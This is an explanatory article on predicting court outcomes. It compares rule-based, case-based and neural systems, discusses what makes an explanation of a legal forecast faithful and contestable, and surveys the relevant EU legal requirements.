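# Explaining predicted court outcomes: rule-based and case-based systems compared with neural classifiers

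## Predicting court outcomes: the basic ideas and the first systems

Outcome prediction means forecasting which side will win a court case or what the court will order. Lawyers have always done this from experience, and since the late 1950s researchers have tried to do it by calculation. Their programs take a description of a dispute and return a result such as "the plaintiff wins" (the plaintiff is the party who sues). Some programs also give reasons. Many researchers think a prediction without reasons does little to help a lawyer or litigant, and they have argued for decades about which kind of program can give useful ones.

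Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defined the law in 1897 as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) lists everyday decisions for which lawyers want a forecast: whether to take a case, whether to settle, and whether to accept the sum offered. Commercial products serve this demand. Blue J, which deals mostly with tax and employment law in Canada and the US, is available to private practitioners and some government agencies, according to a University of Toronto guide to legal technology.

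Giving predictions to judges is more contentious. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the Relevance of Algorithmic Decision Predictors for Judicial Decision Making*, discuss programs that forecast the decision a judge is about to make, and report the claim that judges who consult them will be more consistent and less biased. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* describes how some proponents want a "monitor" that shows the judge what the rational decision would be, given how similar cases were decided.

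Studies define the outcome of a case differently. It may be the winner or, in criminal cases, the charge, the applicable article of law or the length of the sentence. Appeals further complicate the definition, because a higher court can reverse the result and a still higher one can restore it.

The input varies even more. In the older systems, a person reads the case and fills in a list of features, while later systems work from the text. Ashley (2017) notes in *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes* that a program can easily extract the names of judges and law firms from a document, but these carry no information about the merits of the dispute. Recurring patterns of fact carry a good deal of that information but are much harder to extract. Using judges' names can also be illegal. In 2019 France banned the reuse of judges' identities to analyse or predict their decisions, with a penalty of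 up to five years in prison.

Early statistical studies made little use of judges' reasons. In one of the first, a 1957 study of the US Supreme Court, Fred Kort identified facts that had influenced a set of decided cases, used a formula to give each fact a numerical value, and used the values to predict the remaining cases. He took the facts from the justices' opinions but deliberately left out the reasoning. In 1963 Stuart Nagel compared three standard statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases, using a punched card for each case. In *Judicial Prediction and Analysis from Empirical Probability Tables*, he later described such techniques as a way to synthesise precedents as well as forecast new cases.

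### Three ways to predict one dispute

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat after three years, and the landlord keeps the deposit because of a wine stain on the carpet. Nobody made an inventory when the tenant moved in. The tenant sues.

A rule-based system predicts an outcome by applying written if-then rules. One possible rule is that if the damage goes beyond ordinary wear and the landlord can prove the carpet's original condition, the landlord may keep the cost of repair. Without an inventory the landlord has no proof, so the second condition fails and the program predicts a win for the tenant. The rules may come from legislation, an expert's knowledge or both. This rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide whether a wine stain counts as "ordinary wear". *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes law as a field where experts make reasoned decisions even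 though the rules are incomplete, use terms without clear definitions and sometimes contradict each other.

A case-based system compares the new dispute with decided ones. Perhaps one tenant who burned a carpet got the deposit back because there was no inventory, while another lost, also without an inventory, because the landlord had dated photographs. Our landlord has no photographs, so the new case looks more like the first. This is close to what lawyers do in countries whose courts follow precedent under *stare decisis*, which requires courts to decide similar cases similarly. But *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) points out that the principle doesn't define what makes two cases similar, and that the answer can depend on which side is arguing.

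The third approach is statistical learning. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a new item to a category. Here the examples might be 2,000 old deposit disputes, each with its features and its result. The program learns which combinations of features tend to go with which results, and might then give this tenant an 81% chance of winning. Its developers don't have to write a rule about inventories or explain what an inventory is for, but they do have to find the 2,000 cases. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The Benefits and Dangers of Using Machine Learning to Support Making Legal Predictions*, notes that law has far less data than medicine, and that the data is less clean.

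The boundaries between these approaches are loose. *Predicting Judicial Decisions* (1974) describes an early system by Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard that compared cases with one another, but only by counting. It covered 64 Canadian capital gains cases, which were disputes over whether a profit was taxable income or an untaxed capital gain, and described each case by the answers to 46 yes/no questions.

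The method is called nearest-neighbour classification. Cunningham and Delany divide it into two stages, finding the decided cases closest to the new one and then using their results to classify it. With yes/no features, the simplest measure of distance between two cases is the number of questions on which their answers differ. Suppose the three nearest cases differ from the new one on 2, 6 and 8 questions, and the court held the profit untaxed in the closest case and taxable in the other two. A simple majority vote gives "taxable" by two to one. If each vote instead counts in inverse proportion to distance, the closest case has a weight of 1/2, the other two have a combined weight of 1/6 + 1/8, or about 0.29, and the prediction changes to "untaxed".

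A tax lawyer could usefully look up the neighbouring cases, but Mackaay and Robillard's program offered no legal argument. It counted differences without weighting them, so a trivial answer mattered as much as a decisive one. The count also did not show which side an answer helped or why a court should care about it.

### Scoring a predictor

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It can make a program look better than it is when one side usually wins. For example, if tenants won 80 of 100 deposit disputes, a program that always predicted a win for the tenant would be 80% accurate but useless, because it would never identify a case the landlord would win.

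Precision and recall expose this by looking at one outcome at a time. Suppose a better program predicts a landlord win in 16 of the 100 disputes and is right in 12 of them. Its precision for landlord wins is 12/16, or 75%: when it predicts a landlord win, that is how often the landlord did win. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, the share of actual landlord wins that it found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

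F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a program can't get a good F1 if either one is low. This program also got 76 of the tenants' wins right, so its accuracy is 88%. That is only eight points higher than the accuracy of the worthless program, which has zero recall for landlord wins.

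Some systems may also abstain, which means they make no prediction when their evidence is inconclusive. This makes scores harder to compare. A program that abstains on 10 of the 100 disputes and gets 81 of the other 90 right is 90% accurate on the cases it answered and 81% accurate if abstentions count as failures. Either figure is acceptable if the reader knows which one it is.

Researchers have to test a program on cases it has not seen, because it could simply look up the result of a case it has. Holding cases back from a small collection leaves few to predict from, so the usual remedy is leave-one-out testing, in which the program predicts each case from all the others. With a collection of 64 cases, the size of Mackaay and Robillard's, this takes 64 rounds, each using 63 cases to predict the remaining one. If 48 of the predictions are right, the accuracy is 75%.

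Leave-one-out testing lets a program use a 1968 decision to predict one from 1960, when the later decision did not yet exist. Daniel Katz and colleagues avoided this in their study of the US Supreme Court by using only information available before each decision. Their classifier correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 case outcomes spanning nearly two centuries.

### HYPO and the law of trade secrets

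Much of the research on case-based prediction concerns American trade secret law. A trade secret is commercially valuable information, such as a manufacturing process, that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The owner can sue a competitor who misappropriates it, either by using information they knew was confidential or by obtaining it through dubious means such as bribery or deception. The competitor will typically reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it independently. Courts may therefore have to ask the same questions in cases about completely different products: how careful the plaintiff was, whom the plaintiff told, what the defendant promised and how the defendant got the information.

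HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, was the first legal program to reason with actual precedents. Its designers needed a way to compare cases that look nothing alike. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon gives the example of a famous line of decisions that treat a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car. All are dangerous, though not visibly so, and a list of everyday facts would not reveal this similarity.

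HYPO used dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case along which one party's position gets stronger or weaker. Each dimension has prerequisites that determine whether it applies to a case, and a particular fact that fixes the case's place on the scale. The dimension for disclosed secrets, for example, applies if the plaintiff disclosed something to outsiders, and the plaintiff's position gets weaker as the number of outsiders rises. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases, and usually only four or five dimensions applied to any one case.

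Bench-Capon gives two reasons for not fitting a statistical model to these cases. The aim was to model how lawyers reason, and they don't reason that way. More importantly, a statistical fit would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases, far too many to analyse by hand in a doctoral project.

The program instead ranked precedents by overlap. It treated one precedent as more "on point" than another only if the first shared with the new case every dimension that the other did, plus at least one more. A precedent that shared three dimensions therefore did not outrank one that shared two different ones. The program then built an argument in three steps, which Ashley and Rissland illustrate with a dispute drawn from *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, sold it to public retail establishments and disclosed details of it to others. It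 accused Kawneer of stealing the secret.

The defendant first cites a precedent (a decided case that resembles this one) and asks for the same result. HYPO selected *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost.

The plaintiff responds by distinguishing the precedent, which means pointing out a difference that gives the court a reason not to follow it. Crown had told only a handful of outsiders (five in the paper's text, seven in its printed example of the argument), while the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100. The plaintiff can also cite a counterexample, a case that resembles the new one but had the opposite outcome from the precedent. HYPO cited *Data General*, where the plaintiff won despite disclosures to 6,000 outsiders.

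The defendant then distinguishes *Data General*. The outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret, and Crown's had not.

HYPO could also vary the facts. If Crown's outsiders had agreed to confidentiality, *Data General* would share more with the dispute than *Midland-Ross* does, and the plaintiff would have the better argument. A lawyer can use this to see which fact may decide the case. On the actual facts, the closest precedents all favoured the defendant. Ashley and Rissland read this as the sign of a strong defence, which is close to a prediction. The real court ruled against Crown's claim and cited *Midland-Ross*. That is encouraging, but it is a single case picked as an illustration.

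### CATO: factors and issues

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and Vincent Aleven, a doctoral student, built CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from cases. CATO kept HYPO's subject, enlarged the collection to 148 cases, and replaced dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a recurring pattern of fact, such as "the plaintiff took security measures", that is either present in a case or absent. Each factor always favours the same side, with 13 favouring the plaintiff and 13 the defendant.

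This is simpler than a scale, but it loses differences of degree. HYPO could generate arguments about whether five disclosures are as bad as 100. In CATO, the person who analyses the case decides beforehand whether there were enough disclosures to count against the plaintiff, and the program takes that decision as input. A missing factor does not automatically help the other side. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) notes that CATO has no factor for a plaintiff who disclosed nothing, because its designers found no judge who had treated that as a strength. They did find judges who held a complete lack of security measures against the plaintiff, so they made that a factor for the defendant.

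When cases are described by factors, distinguishing a precedent is a simple matter of comparing the factors in the two cases. In the following invented example, the plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won.

| Factor | Favours | In the precedent | In the new case | Can the defendant use the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No difference |
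| Secrets disclosed to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes: the new plaintiff is weaker |
| Information could be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | Yes | Yes: the new defendant is stronger |
| Unique product | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No: it helps the new plaintiff |

The defence can distinguish the precedent by citing plaintiff factors found only in the precedent and defendant factors found only in the new case. It has no reason to mention the unique product, which favours the plaintiff.

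Some of these differences matter more than others, and CATO's second innovation was a way to argue about how much they matter. Aleven and Ashley arranged the factors in a hierarchy. Individual factors support or undermine more abstract ones, such as "the defendant used questionable means", and these are linked to five issues. An issue is a legal question that the court must settle to reach an outcome, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Suppose the defendant in the precedent used deception, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee instead. The plaintiff can downplay this difference because both facts support the finding that the defendant used questionable means. If nothing in the new case makes up for the missing deception, the defence can emphasise the difference.

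Rissland and colleagues report that, in a controlled experiment, CATO taught basic skills of case-based argument as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. This is good evidence that its arguments resemble the ones law students have to learn, but little evidence of how well it could forecast outcomes, which was not its purpose. The program could describe the same case differently depending on which side it was arguing for, as an advocate would.

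HYPO and CATO both generated arguments for each side and, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson put it, left the choice between them to the user, although rule-based systems of the period could already predict an outcome. A CATO user still had to judge whether the differences from a precedent were important enough to justify a different result. A past case rarely settled the matter, because thirteen factors on each side allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations per side and about 67 million possible pairings, compared with 148 decided cases. Aleven later showed that CATO's criteria for selecting relevant precedents had some predictive value, and Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, used CATO's factors in Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that predicts which side will win.

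## What an explanation of a legal decision has to do

An explanation of a court decision can cover what caused the judge to decide that way, what justifies the decision in law, or how a program predicted it. People discussing explainable prediction often switch between these without saying so. A program can explain one of them well and still give a litigant no information about the other two.

### Causes, reasons and program steps

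Suppose the court orders the landlord to return the tenant's deposit in the wine stain case, as the classifier had forecast at 81%. Someone who asks why could get three true answers.

The written judgment contains the reasons: without an inventory, the landlord can't prove that the carpet was clean when the tenant moved in.

The causes of a decision may differ from the legal reasons given for it. For example, a judge who lost rental deposits as a student might come to dislike an evasive landlord early in the hearing, and only then look for a rule that settles the case.

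The classifier's steps are different again. Suppose its developers had no data on inventories, and it arrived at 81% because the tenant sued in a court where tenants usually win, the landlord had no lawyer and the sum was small.

Changing one fact can affect the court's reason, the forecast and the judge's decision differently. If the landlord finds a signed inventory, the court's reason no longer holds, but the forecast stays at 81%. If the tenant has to sue in the next town, the forecast might fall to 68%, although the legal merits are the same. If the landlord had been more likeable, the same judge might have taken his word for the state of the carpet and written an equally convincing judgment.

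Lawyers care most about the reasons for a decision, because an appeal court can examine them. A cause can't replace a reason, however well documented it is. Eliot quotes a deliberately fanciful example in which a lawyer has had the judge watched every morning. The plaintiff wins 84% of the time when the judge has breakfast at McDonald's, and the defendant wins 90% of the time when the judge has it at Dunkin' Donuts. The lawyer points out that the judge ate at McDonald's today and asks the court to find for his client, the plaintiff. If the figures held up, a gambler should use them, but they would give the judge no reason to rule for either side.

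A program's steps may not match the causes of an outcome either. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023) discusses classifiers that use the lawyer's identity. If one lawyer's clients nearly always win, the lawyer may be very good in court or may turn away weak cases. If the lawyer wins by turning away weak cases, the strength of the claims produces the wins, and a client with a weak claim would gain nothing by hiring that lawyer.

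### Four tests

An explanation of a forecast is useful to a lawyer or litigant if it connects what the program did to reasons that a court could give, and if people can check the connection. That suggests four questions to ask of any system:

1. Is the explanation in legal terms?
2. Is it faithful to the prediction?
3. Does it show the other side's best case?
4. Can the person affected contest it?

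The requirement that an explanation use legal terms has the widest support. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that showing people an algorithm's steps generally helps them only if those steps use concepts that have a legal meaning or describe the facts of the case. A neural network's connection weights may help an engineer find a fault, but a tenant could not make sense of them. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, reach a similar conclusion about judges. A program that works from word patterns may treat two cases as alike because they differ by only a few words, even when those words are legally decisive, and a judge who sees only the prediction cannot notice the mistake.

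An explanation of a legal decision needs more than legal vocabulary. Bex and Prakken doubt that a list of similar past cases is a genuine legal explanation, since someone still has to explain why the similarity matters. In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon find a gap even in explanations that use factors, as CATO's did. A company may learn from such an explanation that it lost despite the factor "the plaintiff took security measures", but not why a locked filing cabinet counts as a security measure. In many disputes, the parties disagree about whether the facts establish a factor.

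Faithfulness is harder to check, because an unfaithful explanation can look perfect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its result, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to readers. People often confuse the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that readers judge an explanation by how well it fits what they already believe, so it can convince them even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

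Suppose the deposit classifier came with a second program trained on real judgments to write explanations. It might tell the tenant that the landlord is likely to lose because he has no inventory. This explanation is legally sound, and the tenant's lawyer would accept it, but the inventory played no part in the 81% forecast. The lawyer would wrongly believe that the forecast reflected the most important fact in the case, and would rely on it too much. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. Branting has a similar worry about post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation after an opaque system has made its prediction. The same doubt applies to reasoning that a language model writes out.

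A check on faithfulness is useful only if an explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some methods for explaining neural networks gave the same explanation after researchers had replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. Those methods could not have been explaining what the network had learned. For the deposit classifier, the obvious check is to add an inventory to the file and run the program again. The explanation is false if the forecast stays at 81%, but contains a little truth if the forecast drops to 79%, so it makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

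Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala (2020), in *Explanation in AI and law*, say that explanation has been central to legal AI from the beginning and has become urgent because lay users need to be able to trust the decisions that programs recommend. But trust alone is a risky goal, because a plausible explanation can earn it even when the explanation is wrong.

An explanation should include the other side's best case, because a forecast of 81% means that roughly one such tenant in five loses. A tenant who hears only about the missing inventory doesn't learn about the earlier tenant who lost because of dated photographs. HYPO's distinctions and counterexamples give the user the other side's arguments. According to Branting, most useful explanations compare the actual result with one that the user expected or wanted. A litigant with a poor forecast, for example, wants to know why it is so low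 and what would raise it.

Judges may need to see the case against a predicted outcome even more than litigants do. Bex and Prakken warn that judges told by their court to consult a forecast may feel pressure to accept it and may think less hard about the case. If every judge followed the program every time, its accuracy would rise to 100%, and nobody would learn anything from that figure. An explanation that sets out the strongest argument against the predicted result at least gives the judge something to think about. Bex and Prakken don't propose this remedy, which would need testing.

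A person needs something specific to deny in order to contest a forecast. Branting gives the example of benefits for American military veterans, which require military service, an injury connected with that service, a current disability, and a causal link between the injury and the disability. A veteran told by a program that only the causal link is missing can ask a doctor for a letter about it, but one given only a 23% chance of success can do nothing except give up or hope. The tenant could likewise dispute a fact (there was an inventory after all), how a term applies to it (a wine stain is ordinary wear), or the rule itself.

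A person contesting a decision also needs someone who can listen. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, point out that people can question judges and their clerks, and rebuke them if they discriminate. Many proprietary programs offer no equivalent. Pasquale and Cashwell are particularly concerned about a classifier that gets a case wrong because its wording resembles that of a very different case. Even a list of the words that decided the prediction might not reveal the mistake to the person it hurt. Whether someone can contest a forecast therefore depends on both the program and the procedure around it, and the developer controls only the program.

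None of the four tests is as easy to score as accuracy. Bex and Prakken think a knowledge-based system, which applies a model of legal reasoning, can in principle give a genuine legal explanation, but they don't accept good predictions as proof that it does. They want legal experts to rate the explanations, as doctors once rated the advice of MYCIN, an early medical program. Good ratings wouldn't show that the explanations help, so Bex and Prakken also want experiments on whether judges decide better with them. Dutch researchers ran several user studies of this general kind in the late 1980s and 1990s, with civil servants who decided benefit claims. Bex and Prakken find such work rare now, and partly blame the field's focus on measures that can be calculated automatically.

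### When a probability may be enough

Many litigants could reasonably say that they don't want any of this. Suppose the deposit is €1,200, the landlord offers €900 to settle, and losing in court would cost the tenant €300. With an 81% chance of winning, going to court is worth

0.81 × €1,200 − 0.19 × €300 = €972 − €57 = €915

on average, slightly more than the offer. The break-even point is 80%. Legal reasons appear nowhere in this sum, and a tenant who had them without the probability could not do it.

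*Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* argues for such forecasts on the grounds that many people cannot afford a lawyer. It cites a 2017 American study in which low-income households got inadequate or no legal help for 86% of their civil legal problems. People pay lawyers partly for an estimate of their chances, so a cheap and accurate forecast could save some of them the fee. It could also help lawyers decide which cases to take, and perhaps lead them to accept types of claim they had wrongly thought hopeless.

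This argument is strongest for someone who faces many similar decisions. Bex and Prakken compare a gambler, who wants to win over the long run, with a bank that grants loans. The bank can sensibly rely on statistics about classes of customers because it cares about total losses, but each customer wants the bank to look at their own circumstances. Bex and Prakken would not object in principle to judges always following a program if research showed that judges made fewer mistakes that way, and if the legal system's main aim were to minimise mistakes. But they think most legal procedures aim instead to do justice in the individual case.

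A tenant with one deposit is closer to the customer than to the bank. Bex and Prakken explain the difficulty with a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian, until we learn that he has a Dutch surname. Our tenant may have a text message in which the landlord admits that the carpet was already ruined, or may know that the landlord has photographs. Either would move the true chance well away from 81%, and the tenant can't tell how far to adjust without knowing which facts the program used. A drop of just two percentage points would change which decision is right. Even a gambler therefore has some use for a faithful explanation, though it needn't be in legal terms.

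*Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* warns that a program trained on old cases may give poor odds to claims that courts have not yet accepted, which discourages people from bringing them and leaves the old pattern in place over the long term. A percentage alone does not show that a claim scored badly because nobody had tried it before.

### Do stated reasons matter to judges?

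A more radical objection is that judges' written reasons hide what really drives their decisions. Legal realists have made versions of this argument since the early twentieth century. Pasquale and Cashwell quote a modern one from Christine Remington, a Wisconsin assistant attorney general, who defended opaque sentencing software by calling the judge's head "a black box, too". If this objection is right, a program that tracks a judge's habits is closer to the truth than one that gives legal reasons, since the second only imitates what judges write to hide their real reasons.

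The best-known evidence comes from a contest to predict the 78 cases of the US Supreme Court's 2002–03 term. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014) describe it in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*. A simple decision tree, a branching series of questions, correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, while law professors and practitioners predicted 59%. The experts did slightly better on the votes of individual justices, with 67.9% against the tree's 66.7%. The designers had chosen a single tree so that lawyers could read it. The tree illustrates why the tests are separate, because a lawyer could follow every step, which made its explanation entirely faithful, but the steps used crude characteristics of the case and gave the lawyer no argument to put to the Court.

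Katz and colleagues gave up that readability because single trees tend to be unstable. Their program used more than 90 variables, including the legal issue, the type of petitioner, the party of the president who appointed each justice, and how often that justice had voted liberal or conservative. It built 4,000 partly random trees, combined their answers to forecast each justice's vote, and predicted the outcome from the majority of those forecast votes. On 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013, it was right 69.7% of the time. Always predicting that the Court would reverse the lower court would have been nearly as accurate, at 66%.

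They then measured how much each variable contributed to the predictions. Voting trends in the Supreme Court, among its individual justices and in the lower courts accounted for about 73% of the predictive power, information about the case for 23%, and background on the justices and the Court for the remaining 4%.

The figures don't show that law is responsible for less than a quarter of what the Supreme Court does. The program had no access to the parties' arguments, the precedents or most of the facts, so it could not have given them any weight. The group "information about the case" also includes things other than law, and its largest single contribution came from the month in which the Court heard the argument. Many of the trend variables contain information about the case too, because the program calculated them separately for each legal issue or type of petitioner. Katz and colleagues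 warn that the variables are highly correlated, which makes the individual shares hard to interpret.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman have since replaced this model. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) reports the 70.2% accuracy mentioned earlier but gives no new breakdown by type of variable. Guessing whichever outcome had been more common in the previous ten years scored 67.5%, although the researchers chose the ten-year period with hindsight, which favours this rule. The model's advantage of under three points is real over 28,000 cases, but too small to be much use to a litigant. The model has also performed less well relative to simple guessing since John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

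The Supreme Court is an odd place to test the realist claim. It mostly chooses its own cases and tends to choose those on which lower courts and lawyers disagree, so disputes with an obvious legal answer rarely reach it.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) covers more ordinary disputes, in which French appeal courts decide where children will live after their parents separate. The civil code lists factors for the judge to consider but does not rank them. Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from 18,937 rulings. He trained a separate classifier for each of 13 judges who had made more than 300 rulings, and a general one on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Each classifier predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both.

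The study's headline comparison is an F1 of 92.85% for the best judge-specific classifier against 82.63% for the general one. These figures come from different cases, the first from only 63 rulings by one judge and the second from 2,376 rulings by the judges in the general pool. Zambrano also ran both kinds of classifier on the same judge's cases, which is a much fairer comparison. The judge-specific version then scored higher for all 13 judges with one learning method, by about five points on average, and for nine of the 13 with each of two other methods.

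That is decent evidence that the judge makes a difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Zambrano counted each child's ruling separately, and siblings usually end up in the same home. If one sibling's ruling was in a judge's training data and the other's was in the test data, the judge-specific classifier had an unfair advantage, because the general one had seen neither. Most of the judges also sat in a single court, so some of what looks like a judge's personal habit may be local practice.

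In Zambrano's results, the predictions depended most on what the parents had asked for and the child's own preference. Removing this information lowered F1 by as much as 30 points, whereas removing the information about abuse, neglect, addiction and other aspects of parental behaviour made hardly any difference. Only 6.9% of the rulings mention abuse by the father, so it could decide every one of those cases and still add little to average performance. The result therefore doesn't show that judges ignore abuse, and a ranking of variables over thousands of cases is a poor guide to the reason for any one decision. The parents' requests are legally relevant as well as predictive, because French civil judges may rule only on what the parties ask for.

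In other fields the judge seems to matter far more. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted asylum decisions better than the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution. A lawyer or anyone trying to reform the system would want to know this, but an applicant could not give the judge this as a reason to grant asylum.

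The realists are probably right that who decides affects the result, and a forecast that leaves out the judge may be less accurate. But the judge's reasons still matter. A judge who dislikes a landlord has to find a legal ground for ruling against him, and sometimes there isn't one. The losing party can attack a bad ground on appeal. Pasquale and Cashwell answer the "black box" comparison in a similar way, arguing that nobody can see into a judge's head but a judge must explain an important decision in public.

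### What the law requires

In Europe that obligation comes partly from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a fair hearing generally requires courts to give reasons. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a man who rented premises for a bar argued that his landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled against him without mentioning this argument. The European Court found a violation because the argument, if correct, would have decided the case. Courts don't have to answer everything the parties say, but they must address an argument that could decide the case. This is close to the demand that an explanation should address the other side's best case.

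The duty to give reasons has exceptions, such as juries in England and the US, which normally don't explain their verdicts. A judge who must give reasons can't do so by citing a program's percentage, however accurate the program is.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for software that courts use. It classifies a system as high-risk if its intended use is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, also counts. Administrative tools, for instance ones that remove names from judgments, do not. A provider may also argue that its system only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. Developers of high-risk systems must make the output interpretable for the people who use it and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but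 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. (The other new date, 2 August 2028, is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.)

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are subject to a decision that relies on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed fields, including the administration of justice. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful account of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only where a system counts as high-risk, so it is unclear how much use it will be before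 December 2027. It does not require an account of how the program reached its output.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer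 may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, and the court linked the right to the customer's ability to challenge the decision. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so it normally doesn't cover a judge who reads a forecast, considers the case and then decides. The boundary is not entirely clear, because in an earlier case the same court treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender relied on it heavily.

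These rules leave out most of the uses for which people have built outcome predictors. The AI Act's rules for courts cover judicial authorities and those acting for them, so they don't apply to a law firm that privately forecasts a client's chances, a company deciding whether to settle, an investor deciding whether to fund a lawsuit, or a tenant who types the facts into a website. The opposing party usually has no right to know that a forecast exists. An insurer whose software automatically refused to pay for someone's lawsuit might owe that person an explanation under the GDPR, if a court considered the effect on them serious enough. A French firm that built its forecast on named judges would face France's criminal ban on profiling them. Zambrano complied with the ban by replacing each judge's name with a seven-letter word from the dictionary, so a parent who knows which judge will hear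 the case cannot find out which of the 13 classifiers to use.

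## Early neural networks: welfare benefits and the division of property

HYPO and CATO needed a person to analyse every precedent. By the early 1990s several researchers were trying neural networks on legal problems, partly because a network seemed to need only decided cases and their results.

A neural network is a classifier built from simple units called nodes, which are arranged in layers. Each fact about a case enters as a number, such as 1 if the landlord has no inventory and 0 if he has one. A node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

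output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias

Suppose a single node for the deposit dispute has a weight of 2 for a missing inventory, a weight of −3 for dated photographs and a bias of −0.5. With no inventory and no photographs, z is 1.5 and the output is 0.82, which favours the tenant. If the landlord has photographs but still no inventory, z drops to −1.5 and the output to 0.18. Training starts from random weights. The program compares each output with the court's result and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until it gets most of the examples right.

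A lawyer could read the weights of that single node as reasons of a sort, because they show, for example, that photographs count against the tenant. But most networks have at least one hidden layer of nodes between the facts and the output. A network with 64 facts, 12 hidden nodes and one output has 780 weights. A missing inventory might raise the output of five hidden nodes and lower that of the other seven, and each node combines it with the 63 other facts. The effect of the missing inventory then depends on the rest of the case, and no single weight expresses it.

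### An invented benefit with a known rule

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a network that classifies legal cases well also does so for acceptable reasons. In a real and poorly understood area of law nobody could have marked the network's reasons right or wrong, so he made up a welfare benefit and wrote its rule himself. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

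1. They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. Their capital is no more than £3,000.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts are enough to decide any claim, but Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would impair the networks' performance. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them with eligible claimants. The 1,200 ineligible claimants came in six groups of 200, each designed to fail one particular condition. He set their other facts at random, so most of them failed several conditions.

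He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tried them on 2,000 new cases. They scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

Bench-Capon then varied claimants' ages from 0 to 100 while keeping every other condition satisfied. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted nearly everyone, even at very low ages, and made no distinction between men and women. The network with three layers responded to age, but it accepted people far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When Bench-Capon varied the distance to the hospital in the same way, it made no difference to any of the networks' decisions. A 25-year-old who failed the distance condition could therefore have received this pensioners' benefit if the other four conditions were met.

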